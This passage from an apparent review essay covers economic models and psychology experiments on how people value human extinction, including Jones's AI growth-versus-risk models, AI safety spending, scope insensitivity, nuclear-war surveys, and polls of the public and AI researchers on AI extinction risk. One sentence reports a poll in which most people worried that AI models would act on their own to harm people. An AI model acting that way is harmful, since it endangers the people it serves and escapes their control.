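where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at 6 for the average American today, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption about $40,000. If δ is 1%, another year of AI brings 10% growth at a cost of 6%, and people should go on. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when v reaches 10.

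How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility:

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

People should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if γ is 1, but stop after less than five years if γ is 2. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, the cost of the first year is 12%, so they should never start, for either value of γ. Jones says he made up both values of δ to illustrate the trade-off.

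The curvature matters so much because utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, the model gives a year of life today a utility of 6, and even infinite consumption could raise it only to 7. No increase in wealth could then justify a one-off extinction risk above one in seven. With γ at 3, the highest justifiable risk is one in 13. With γ at 1, utility has no upper limit, and a big enough increase in wealth could justify any risk short of certain extinction.

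The length of humanity's future makes no difference in this model, because a longer future increases the gain and the loss equally, as it does with a technology that improves every future century.

Whether the gamble is worth taking also depends on how much a person already consumes. When γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 times her annual consumption. She should want to run the AI even when δ is 2%, while the average American should refuse. Both would face the extinction risk, so one of them has to accept the other's choice.

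Jones finds one large exception to the result that a higher γ justifies more caution. If AI also leads to cures that lengthen people's lives, the benefit of the extra years doesn't shrink as people get richer. Someone who cared only about her years of life, and who could double the number she had left, should accept any risk of death up to 50%. In his fuller model, such gains can make large extinction risks acceptable even to a planner who gives the future nearly as much weight as the present.

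### How much to spend on making AI safe

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

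His main case again counts only people alive now. It assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, that money could remove half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's national output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. When Jones drew the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges, the best level of spending averaged above 8% of output and was at least 1% in most cases.

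Jones's 15.8% of output is about $4.4 trillion a year for the United States, and Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $40 billion a year. Both analyses leave out future generations and use similar values of life. Their spending figures differ by a factor of about 100 because Shulman and Thornley price a list of particular measures, while Jones assumes that there will always be something useful to buy, with returns that diminish along a smooth curve. His answer depends heavily on where that curve starts, and the best amount to spend in his main case falls to zero if a whole year's output would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk. There is hardly any evidence about the true figure, and Jones says in an article by Gilson (2026) that he can't give an exact number for the right amount to spend.

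### Several catastrophes at once

All these models price one danger, or one package of dangers, at a time. Weitzman mentioned about half a dozen possible disasters that might be as bad as extreme climate change, including pandemics, asteroids and nuclear proliferation. If six such disasters each had a 0.5% chance of ending civilisation and λ were 1,000, people would pay 83% of their consumption to remove any one of them. They can't pay that six times, but by the same formula they would pay about 97% to remove all six together.

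In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that preventing every catastrophe may not be worth the cost, even if preventing each one alone would be. In their basic model, a catastrophe permanently lowers consumption, and preventing it requires giving up a fixed share of consumption forever. In terms of utility, the benefits of preventing several catastrophes add up, but the costs multiply, because each payment leaves people poorer and so the next one reduces their utility more.

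When γ is 2, their rule is to choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

(1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × …

Here c is the share of consumption needed to prevent a catastrophe. B is the benefit of preventing it, which equals 1/(1 − w) − 1, where w is the largest share of consumption people would pay to prevent that catastrophe alone. Suppose there are six catastrophes, and people would pay up to 15% of their consumption to prevent any one of them, while preventing each costs 10%. Preventing any one of them passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. The formula gives 1 for preventing none, 1.06 for preventing one and 1.12 for preventing four, but only 1.09 for preventing all six, so the government should prevent four and accept the risk of the other two.

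A ministry that studies only pandemics therefore can't tell whether its programme is worth the money, even if its own figures are perfect, unless it also knows what the country will spend on reducing the risks from nuclear war and AI. The problem is small when each programme costs a fraction of one per cent of consumption, as Shulman and Thornley's does, but it is serious for anyone who accepts Jones's 15.8% for AI and then does the same calculation for engineered diseases.

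### Working backwards from the price

Nobody can observe the price of extinction, so these models are often more useful in reverse, to work out what someone must believe for her spending to make sense. A society that would pay at most 1% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% risk of extinction has a λ of about 2 in Weitzman's formula, which means it values its existence at about two years' consumption. That is a fiftieth of the value its members' own choices imply for their individual lives. Its government could reply that it doesn't believe the 0.5% figure, or that it doubts the money would remove the risk. Either reply would show which number is in dispute.

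The models can't settle that dispute. Economists estimate γ and the value of life from wages, insurance and medical spending, where the stakes are modest and the rest of the world goes on as before. Applying those estimates to extinction assumes that people's attitudes stay the same when everyone's life is at stake, and no past case exists to test this. Economists also can't learn from market behaviour whether future generations ought to count. Jones includes a term for their welfare and sets it to zero in his main case, which is a moral choice that readers can change.

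## Experiments on how people judge extinction

Psychologists can ask people how bad they think extinction would be, which economists can't infer from wages or insurance premiums. In 1984, Parfit compared peace with a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the first 99% of deaths made more difference than the last 1%. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using studies with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States.

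### Parfit's prediction

They first asked 183 Americans some simpler questions, and 78% called extinction bad. When participants rated how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent it, the average was 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also tended to think that they had a moral obligation to prevent it (5.7), and that funding this work was somewhat more important than funding areas such as education and health care (5.4, where 4 was the midpoint). People with infinite, lexical or finite valuations could all give these answers, and so could someone who thinks extinction is bad only because everyone alive would die.

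To separate these views, the researchers recruited 1,251 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A control group read about three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible, and "no catastrophe" instead of "peace" because people may like peace for other reasons.

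Participants first ranked the outcomes from best to worst. In the control group, 83% put no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last. These participants then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Most chose the first, as Parfit had predicted. Only 23% chose the second, which the researchers call finding extinction "uniquely bad". The figure was 19% in an American sample and 37% among Oxford students.

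Their answers put a limit on how bad they thought extinction was. Let L be the badness of the catastrophe that kills 80%, and D the badness of extinction. The difference between the two catastrophes is the greater one only if

D − L > L, so D > 2L

Three-quarters of the British participants therefore implied that extinction is at most about twice as bad as a catastrophe that kills 80% of people. Anyone who thought extinction infinitely bad and expected the survivors of the lesser catastrophe to recover should have given the other answer, as should anyone who ranked survival above everything else. Most people wanted to prevent extinction but held neither of these views, nor Parfit's.

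However, the question only shows whether participants think extinction is more than twice as bad as the lesser catastrophe. Someone who thinks it is 2.1 times as bad gives the same answer as someone who thinks it is a million times as bad, so the minority needn't share Parfit's view that the difference is "very much greater". In the technology example, the deaths of 80% of people alive would be a loss of less than one unit. A participant could consider extinction a loss of two units, count as finding it uniquely bad, and still adopt the technology.

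The control version also didn't say whether humanity would recover if 80% died, and Parfit's reasoning depends on recovery. A participant who expected no recovery could agree with him about the value of the future and still choose the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying as the greater one.

### Four changes to the question

The researchers suspected that people were thinking mainly about the victims, so they gave two other groups versions with fewer human deaths. In one, the catastrophes killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. In the other, they left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children, much like Schell's imagined substance that sterilises everyone.

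Another group read the control version with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. This group was told that humanity could still have a long future if many people died, but would have none if everyone did. The last group read that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a utopia without war, crime or depression, where people would be much happier than today. After the catastrophe that killed 80%, humanity would first recover to its original size.

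The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected:

| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the increases were statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the American sample, which fell just short. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on immediate suffering and neglect long-term consequences, and that their answers to the control version may not reflect their considered views.

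The reminder is the best evidence of neglect, because it gave participants almost no information they couldn't have worked out themselves. But participants may also have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. No group received a matching reminder to think about the victims, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from remembering the future and how much from taking the hint. Half the British participants still chose the first difference after reading the reminder.

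The zebra result may not reveal any neglect, because people may care about each human for that person's own sake but about zebras mainly as a species. If so, it makes sense that, compared with the deaths that came before, they find the loss of the last zebras especially bad and the loss of the last humans less so.

The utopia version specified a full recovery as well as a wonderful future, so some of the increase from 50% to 77% may come from the guaranteed recovery. It also described a better future than most people expected. Participants in the first American sample thought the future would be roughly as good as the present, and those who expected a better one tended to think extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51). Someone could consistently give different answers to the control and utopia versions, because on a finite valuation D should rise when the future gets better.

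People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers took this as a sign that careful thought favours Parfit's view. This is weak evidence, because people who are good at such puzzles may differ from others in many ways.

### People who work on the problem

The researchers also recruited 71 people through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups devoted to reducing existential risk. All of them named existential risk as their most important cause. Among those who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 of 28 people (86%) found extinction uniquely bad in the control version, and 35 of 37 (95%) did in the utopia version.

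Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be a key reason people devote themselves to preventing extinction. The difference from the public is too large to be due to chance, even with the small sample, but it doesn't show whether the judgement or the commitment came first. Many of these people had probably encountered Parfit's argument in the groups where the researchers recruited them, and some may have accepted it only after joining. The study also didn't include people who accepted the argument and then did nothing about it, so it can't show how often the judgement leads to action.

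### A priority, but not the first

The main follow-up, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), includes a Chinese sample as well as American ones. In each of the three samples that answered the question, 66% to 70% said it would be bad if humanity went extinct in the next 100 years. Most of the rest thought it would be neither good nor bad, and 6% to 9% thought it would be good.

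Participants also rated a list of reasons why extinction might be bad. They gave the highest ratings to the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. The first two concern more than the immediate deaths. People seem to recognise such reasons when someone mentions them, even if they don't think of them unprompted, which fits the reminder experiment.

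How highly people ranked extinction depended on what it was compared with. Among 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society". The typical participant thought the world should spend 11% of its income on this and believed it was already spending 2%. But when a different group of 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Rankings varied more for extinction than for any other issue, so some people evidently put it near the top and others near the bottom.

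The same 185 Americans estimated how likely extinction was this century and how likely it would have to be before it became the top priority. The median answers were 5% and 30%, compared with 15% and 40% in China. For 71% of the Americans, the second figure was higher than the first, so by their own standard extinction wasn't likely enough to be the top priority. Since 63% had said it should be, at least a third of the sample must have given conflicting answers.

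A 5% chance that everyone dies amounts to about 400 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Ranking that risk below homelessness could still be reasonable if people doubt that money would reduce it much. Although 92% of participants thought that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, Coleman and colleagues didn't ask how large a reduction they expected for a given effort. Some participants may also have thought that people suffering now have a stronger claim to help.

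### Trying to change the priority

Coleman's team also ran two experiments to see whether people would give extinction a higher priority if they understood the stakes better. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants began by considering a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. They said how likely that risk would have to be to become society's top priority. All the participants then answered the same question about a risk to everyone on Earth.

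Starting with the city lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, which is still far higher than the death tolls would imply. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the destruction of the city, so someone who would prioritise saving the city only if its destruction were certain should prioritise preventing extinction at a probability of about 0.0125%, if the two risks were equally easy to reduce. The lower threshold had no clear effect on how participants would divide limited resources. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour a current issue such as health care) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risk), the group that started with the city averaged 0.64 and the control group 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

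In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants took a 10-to-15-minute course on expected value, with practice examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Most of them learned the method, and the researchers told them to use it for the remaining questions. Their average on the priority scale was −0.69, compared with −0.68 for the control group. The only clear effect was that their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 12% to 5%. Perhaps the exercises made them more careful with probabilities.

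Coleman and colleagues think that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, and so may not depend much on what they say about likelihood. Their figures give some reason to doubt this. The control groups in the two experiments differed by more than a point on what appears to be the same scale, a much larger difference than either lesson made. People in the first experiment had just read about a risk that would kill everyone if it happened, while people in the second had just estimated how likely extinction was. If that explains the gap, priorities can shift with the order of the questions, even though teaching people the arithmetic changed them little.

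### Dividing a budget between dangers

Even people who put survival first can make poor choices about how to protect it. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, removed the question of how bad extinction is by telling participants what to aim for. They asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between three independent dangers so as to give humanity the best chance of surviving all of them:

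P(survival) = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

Here s is the chance of surviving a danger with no spending on it, v is the share of the budget spent on it, and a is how much that chance would rise if the whole budget were spent on it.

Because the chances of surviving each danger multiply, an improvement of a given size is worth more where survival is less likely. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%, although the increase is eight times as large. The next dollar should therefore go to the danger with the lowest ratio of s + av, the current chance of survival, to a, the increase per dollar.

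Participants spread the money too evenly. They gave more to dangers that money could reduce easily, as they should have, but too little to those that humanity was least likely to survive. In a model the researchers fitted to the answers, participants gave the chance of survival only about a quarter of the weight it had in the best allocations. Describing the dangers in terms of survival instead of disaster didn't help, and neither did telling people how many times higher the chance of surviving each danger would be if the whole budget went to it.

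This mistake matters most when the dangers are far worse than people usually suppose. If humanity has a 95% chance of surviving one danger and a 99% chance of surviving another, the correct rule favours the first by only about 4%, other things being equal. Someone who compared how much each dollar would reduce each risk would do almost as well as possible.

### Two hundred thousand birds

The question about the city came from research on scope insensitivity, the tendency to value a problem much the same however many are affected. In the best-known example, from the early 1990s after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers at two American malls what their households would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Some read that covering the ponds would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000, and others 200,000. The average answers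 were $80, $78 and $88.

Economists call such a survey contingent valuation. It matters in lawsuits over pollution because it can put a price on things nobody buys or sells. Exxon paid for the research on birds, and the results suggested that courts shouldn't rely on the method. Daniel Kahneman had made a similar criticism in 1986, using survey answers about cleaning up lakes in Ontario. Peter Diamond and colleagues later found no significant difference between what people would pay to protect wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres.

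The economist Richard Carson, who defends the method, conceded in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* that surveys can produce these results, but disputed that they are typical. He counted over 30 tests that compared separate groups of people, although critics had said that hardly anyone else had done this. According to an OECD overview, the economist Jerry Hausman was still calling the method "hopeless" in 2012. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians about preventing oil spills of four sizes in the Arctic, and their basic analysis gave ambiguous results.

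Part of the dispute is over how much people's answers should rise with the number of birds. If saving 2,000 birds is worth $80 and every bird counts equally, saving 200,000 is worth $8,000, which few households would pay. Most people have limited money, and they may care less about the second hundred thousand birds than the first. That can explain why the answers didn't rise a hundredfold, but it's harder to explain why they rose only 10%.

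The shoppers may have been thinking about whether bird species would survive rather than how many birds would die. The questionnaires described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, so the shoppers could have concluded that the ponds threatened no species. Someone who cares about a species' survival, and not much about its numbers, should offer about the same in each case, but might pay far more to save the last 2,000 birds on Earth. The survey didn't ask about that, so it provides little evidence of how people value the end of a species, whether birds or humans.

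### One child and millions

The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks people respond weakly to large numbers mainly because of how feelings work. According to his idea of "psychophysical numbing", our sense of lives lost works somewhat like our sense of brightness. We would notice an extra candle in a dark room but not in a floodlit stadium. Similarly, a first death may shock us more than another death added to thousands.

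In experiments published in 1997, Slovic, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked students to rate a plan to save 4,500 lives by bringing clean water to a camp of Rwandan refugees. The students liked the plan better when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. In another experiment, participants said how many lives a medical institute would have to save from a disease to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease threatened 15,000 people, but 100,000 if it threatened 290,000.

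These participants responded more to the share of lives saved than to the number. That can be reasonable, because a programme that saves 40% of a camp may seem better run than one that saves 2%. But the descriptions stated how many people each programme would save, and a life is presumably worth as much in a large camp as in a small one.

Real donations have sometimes followed a similar pattern. In 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic reported an experiment in which people who had just earned $5 could give some of it to a hunger charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Daniel Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues later reported that compassion may begin to fade when there are two children in need instead of one.

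It is unclear how reliable these effects are. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment online with about 1,000 Americans and found that people would not give more to the identified girl. The donations were imaginary, so the result isn't strictly comparable with the original. The original experiment also varied more than the number of people, since a story about a named child differs from a table of statistics in other ways too.

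Numbing could explain the answers to Parfit's comparison even if people don't neglect the future. If horror grew with the logarithm of the number of deaths, the death of all eight billion people would feel only about 1% worse than the death of 6.4 billion. But someone who counted deaths would also find the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying greater, because it involves four times as many deaths. An experiment could distinguish numbing from counting by using a catastrophe that killed 30% of people. Someone who counted deaths would then find the difference between 30% and everyone dying greater, while someone whose feelings followed the logarithm would still find the difference between no catastrophe and 30% dying greater.

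A more basic limitation of the compassion experiments as evidence about extinction is that the refugees and hungry children were alive, and other people would have lived on if they had died. Most of those who would lose their chance of life through extinction don't exist yet. Nobody knows whether compassion that fades when there are many victims instead of one would fade further for people who might never be born, or whether the end of humanity would arouse a different feeling.

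### Agreement, donations and effort

Most experiments on extinction measure opinions, but Syropoulos, Law and colleagues have also tried to measure whether arguments about future people affect what participants do. Their 2023 paper, *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale*, presents a set of seven statements about our duty to future generations and our power to help them. In the first three of its six studies, people who agreed more strongly with such statements were also more concerned about extinction and had a more negative view of it. This is a correlation, so it can't show that changing people's beliefs would change their concern.

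Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations*, tried to change the beliefs directly. Some participants read four pages of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, who argues that future people count morally. Others watched ten minutes of a lecture by him, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Among about 1,000 Americans, both the reading and the lecture increased agreement with the seven statements. The lecture also increased support for laws to protect people living 1,000 years or more from now. Its effect on support for laws to protect people living 100 years from now was unclear, perhaps because many participants already wanted to protect them.

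In a second experiment, participants said how much of a $10 prize they would donate, if they won it, to a charity that works to protect humanity's long-term future. Both the pages and the lecture increased donations by a small amount. But this time the pages didn't clearly increase agreement with the statements, so a change of belief may not explain the larger donations. Reading about future people could have made the charity seem more relevant, or given participants an idea of what the researchers hoped for. A pledge was also unlikely to cost a participant anything, because only one of them would win the prize.

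The third experiment measured effort. Participants could search up to 15 pages of numbers for those with an odd first digit and an even second digit. This dull task earned the same charity between 10 and 30 cents a page. The control group watched a philosophy lecture on another subject, which made the comparison fairer. MacAskill's lecture raised average agreement with the statements from 66 to 71 out of 100, but participants in both groups completed an average of about 3.4 pages.

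People who watched the lecture did no more work than the control group. Syropoulos and colleagues argue that it still increased effort indirectly, by changing beliefs, because people who agreed more strongly with the statements did more pages. But people who already cared about future generations may also be more conscientious or generous in general, which would produce the same correlation even if the lecture motivated nobody. The change in belief was also small, so the experiment can't rule out that a much stronger conviction would have made people work harder.

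## What people say in surveys and what they do

A closed survey question, such as "Are you worried about nuclear war?", names the danger and usually offers a set of answers. An open question, such as "What worries you most?", leaves people to think of the danger themselves. Closed questions measure stated concern, while open ones come closer to measuring felt concern because they show what comes to mind without prompting. But an open question that allows only one answer can miss a worry that many people share. For example, nobody would name extinction if it were everyone's second-greatest worry.

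### Worry about nuclear war

Much of the older evidence is about nuclear war, which many people have expected to end humanity. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) cites a 1984 survey in which 86% of Americans were unsure whether life on Earth would survive a nuclear war. In Russian polls between 2015 and 2018, at least three-quarters of respondents said a nuclear war with NATO would lead to human extinction.

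In the 1980s, many Americans thought nuclear war likely, but few called it one of the country's most important problems, except during a few years in the middle of the decade. *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) asked people who had not chosen the "threat of nuclear war" as the most important danger to explain why. The most common answer was that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment, inflation or budget cuts were immediate concerns. Nuclear war could in fact have started that week. But someone who saw a one-in-three chance of war over 30 years would put the chance for any single year at only about 1.3%, while unemployment was certain.

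In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske drew on more than 50 studies going back to 1945 to compare what people believed about nuclear war with what they felt and did about it. People put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average in a Pittsburgh survey and one in two in a Chicago survey. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor. Fiske concluded that people were in effect giving themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. A patient given those odds by a doctor would probably be very upset. Yet most people seldom thought about nuclear war, although they reported fear and worry when an interviewer asked.

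About 77% of people supported a freeze on both superpowers' nuclear weapons, but most never wrote to a politician, signed a petition or gave money to a campaign. Fiske's 1987 review, *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, describes the same gap between people's belief that nuclear war would be horrific and their lack of feeling or action.

Most people do little about any political issue, as Fiske pointed out, so inactivity alone is weak evidence of indifference. A study of University of New Hampshire students, which Rendall reports, offers a better comparison because it also covers their involvement in other causes. Of the students, 44% thought there was at least an even chance of nuclear war before 2000. More than half were involved in causes such as human rights or the environment, but only 12% had done anything about the nuclear arms race. Students at one university may not resemble the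 public, however.

Closed questions may also cause some of the fear they measure. In a more recent European survey, 39% of people agreed at least partly that they had never seriously worried about nuclear war, while 80% agreed at least partly that the prospect frightened them. At least 19% must therefore have agreed with both statements. Both answers could be true if the prospect frightens these people only when someone brings it up.

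### Polls about AI and extinction

Recent American polls about AI use closed questions, and small differences in wording change what the answers mean. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Even someone who put the chance at one in 10,000 could honestly say she was somewhat concerned.

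In an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The question as reported gave no deadline, so respondents could have had very different timescales in mind. A Public First poll for Politico in September 2026 asked 2,064 adults to choose from several levels of risk. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one.

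Stated concern has also changed differently across political groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so some of the difference may reflect what politicians on each side told them.

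Policy questions are a better guide to how people value extinction, because they require a choice. In the Public First poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted to pause its development, so at least 15% saw that risk and didn't favour a pause. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% preferred that they slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI development completely, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

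Someone who holds an infinite or lexical valuation and thinks that AI adds to the risk of extinction should want to stop AI development, unless stopping would be even riskier. Most people in the CBS poll said that the United States must develop AI faster than China, so some may think that a US halt would leave the risk unchanged or increase it. Others weighed the risk against medical discoveries, as a finite valuation allows.

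These polls don't measure how often people think about the danger. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rank eight issues, human extinction from any cause came sixth. SmarterArticles describes people who read a warning that AI might kill everyone and then ask a chatbot to draft an email. In the Yahoo poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But one person's chatbot use makes almost no difference to the risk, so it doesn't show that they have forgotten the warning or never believed it.

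### What AI researchers worry about most

AI Impacts regularly asks AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. By December 2024 the median for the general version was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%.

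O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, took the other approach. In June and July 2024, the team at University College London asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 3,718 answers from a sample of 4,260 researchers and sorted them by hand into about 50 categories. Some answers went into more than one. These are the four most common categories, followed by those closest to extinction:

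| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues classed only about 126 people's answers as existential risk. Even among researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, only about 5% named existential risk or alignment. The team concluded that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology and worry about how people will use it. Karanam, a member of the team, went further in the title of an article about the results, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

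That title claims more than the question can show. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity may still worry most about misinformation, which she sees every day. If the two surveys, carried out about five months apart, described the same population, 51% of researchers would put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more, and 3.4% would name existential risk as their main worry. At least nine in ten of those who put the chance that high would therefore name something else. Counting all five related categories in the table raises the 3.4% to at most 12%, which still leaves about three-quarters of them naming another worry.

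The comparison is rough because the surveys sampled different groups of researchers, and most of the people invited didn't reply. AI Impacts heard from about 10% of the people it invited in 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started their survey, but the final sample of 4,260 was 4.3% of the 99,516 people invited. More than three-quarters of the final sample worked in universities or research organisations, so the result is weak evidence about the staff of leading AI companies. AI Impacts' sample probably underrepresents those companies too.

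The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the danger was real. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his argument that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median, 5%. This is good evidence that worried researchers weren't overrepresented in the survey. It is weaker evidence against Dietterich's point, since people who have hardly thought about a danger are the most likely to be influenced by how a question is worded.

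A closed list of risks can also make most of them look urgent. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a better than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. An expert can't make all 18 their main worry, so they might rate a risk this highly and still seldom think about it.

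The open answers are also old: researchers gave them before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering (Tech Brew, 2025). In a newer survey, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). That suggests wider concern about the pace of development, but researchers could have many reasons for it besides extinction.

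### Saving for a future that may not come

Decisions about money can show whether people believe what they tell pollsters. Suppose a woman saves $1,000 for 30 years at 3% interest after inflation. She will have about $2,430 at the end, but if there is a one-in-three chance that a war will kill her first, she will spend only about $1,620 of it on average. The risk has the same effect as cutting her interest rate by about 1.4 percentage points. If she believes in the danger, she has a reason to spend more now, even if she can't prevent the war.

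The economist Joel Slemrod looked for this effect in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986). He compared American saving since the Second World War with the "doomsday clock", which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set closer to midnight when they think disaster is nearer. Americans tended to save less when the clock was closer to midnight. But the editors move the clock only every few years, and their fears may differ from the public's.

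In 1990 Slemrod compared private saving in about 20 rich countries with polls on whether a world war was likely. Where the share of people who thought so was ten percentage points higher, private saving was lower by about 4% of income. This difference seems too large for fear of war alone to explain. If only the additional people who thought war likely had changed their behaviour, each would have had to cut their saving by about 40% of their income, far more than most people save. Countries where more people feared war probably also differed in other ways that affected saving.

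Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett then studied individual Americans as the Cold War was ending. In a 1993 paper, they found that people who had come to think nuclear war less likely had more often increased their saving. This avoids comparing whole countries, but growing optimism in general might have led people to report both changes.

These studies give some reason to think fear of nuclear war affected behaviour, even though few people campaigned against it. But they don't show how bad people thought extinction would be. Someone who considers it infinitely bad and someone who cares only about her own life have the same reason to save less if they expect to die soon. Saving can therefore reveal the probability people believe in without revealing their value for D.

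### What interest rates can show

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish apply similar reasoning to whole markets in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. If many people expected to die soon, they would want to spend more and save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract lenders. If people instead expected AI to make them much richer, they would also have less reason to save, because they would have plenty later. Interest rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to cause extinction or enormous growth. In a standard model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

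r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ measures people's impatience, δ is the yearly probability of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ is the curvature of utility from the economic models. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the rate is 3%. Changing investors' expectations gives these results:

| What investors expect | Interest rate after inflation |
|---|---|
| 2% growth and no extinction risk | 3% |
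| The same growth and a 10% risk of extinction over ten years | 4.1% |
| The same growth and a 50% risk of extinction over ten years | 9.7% |
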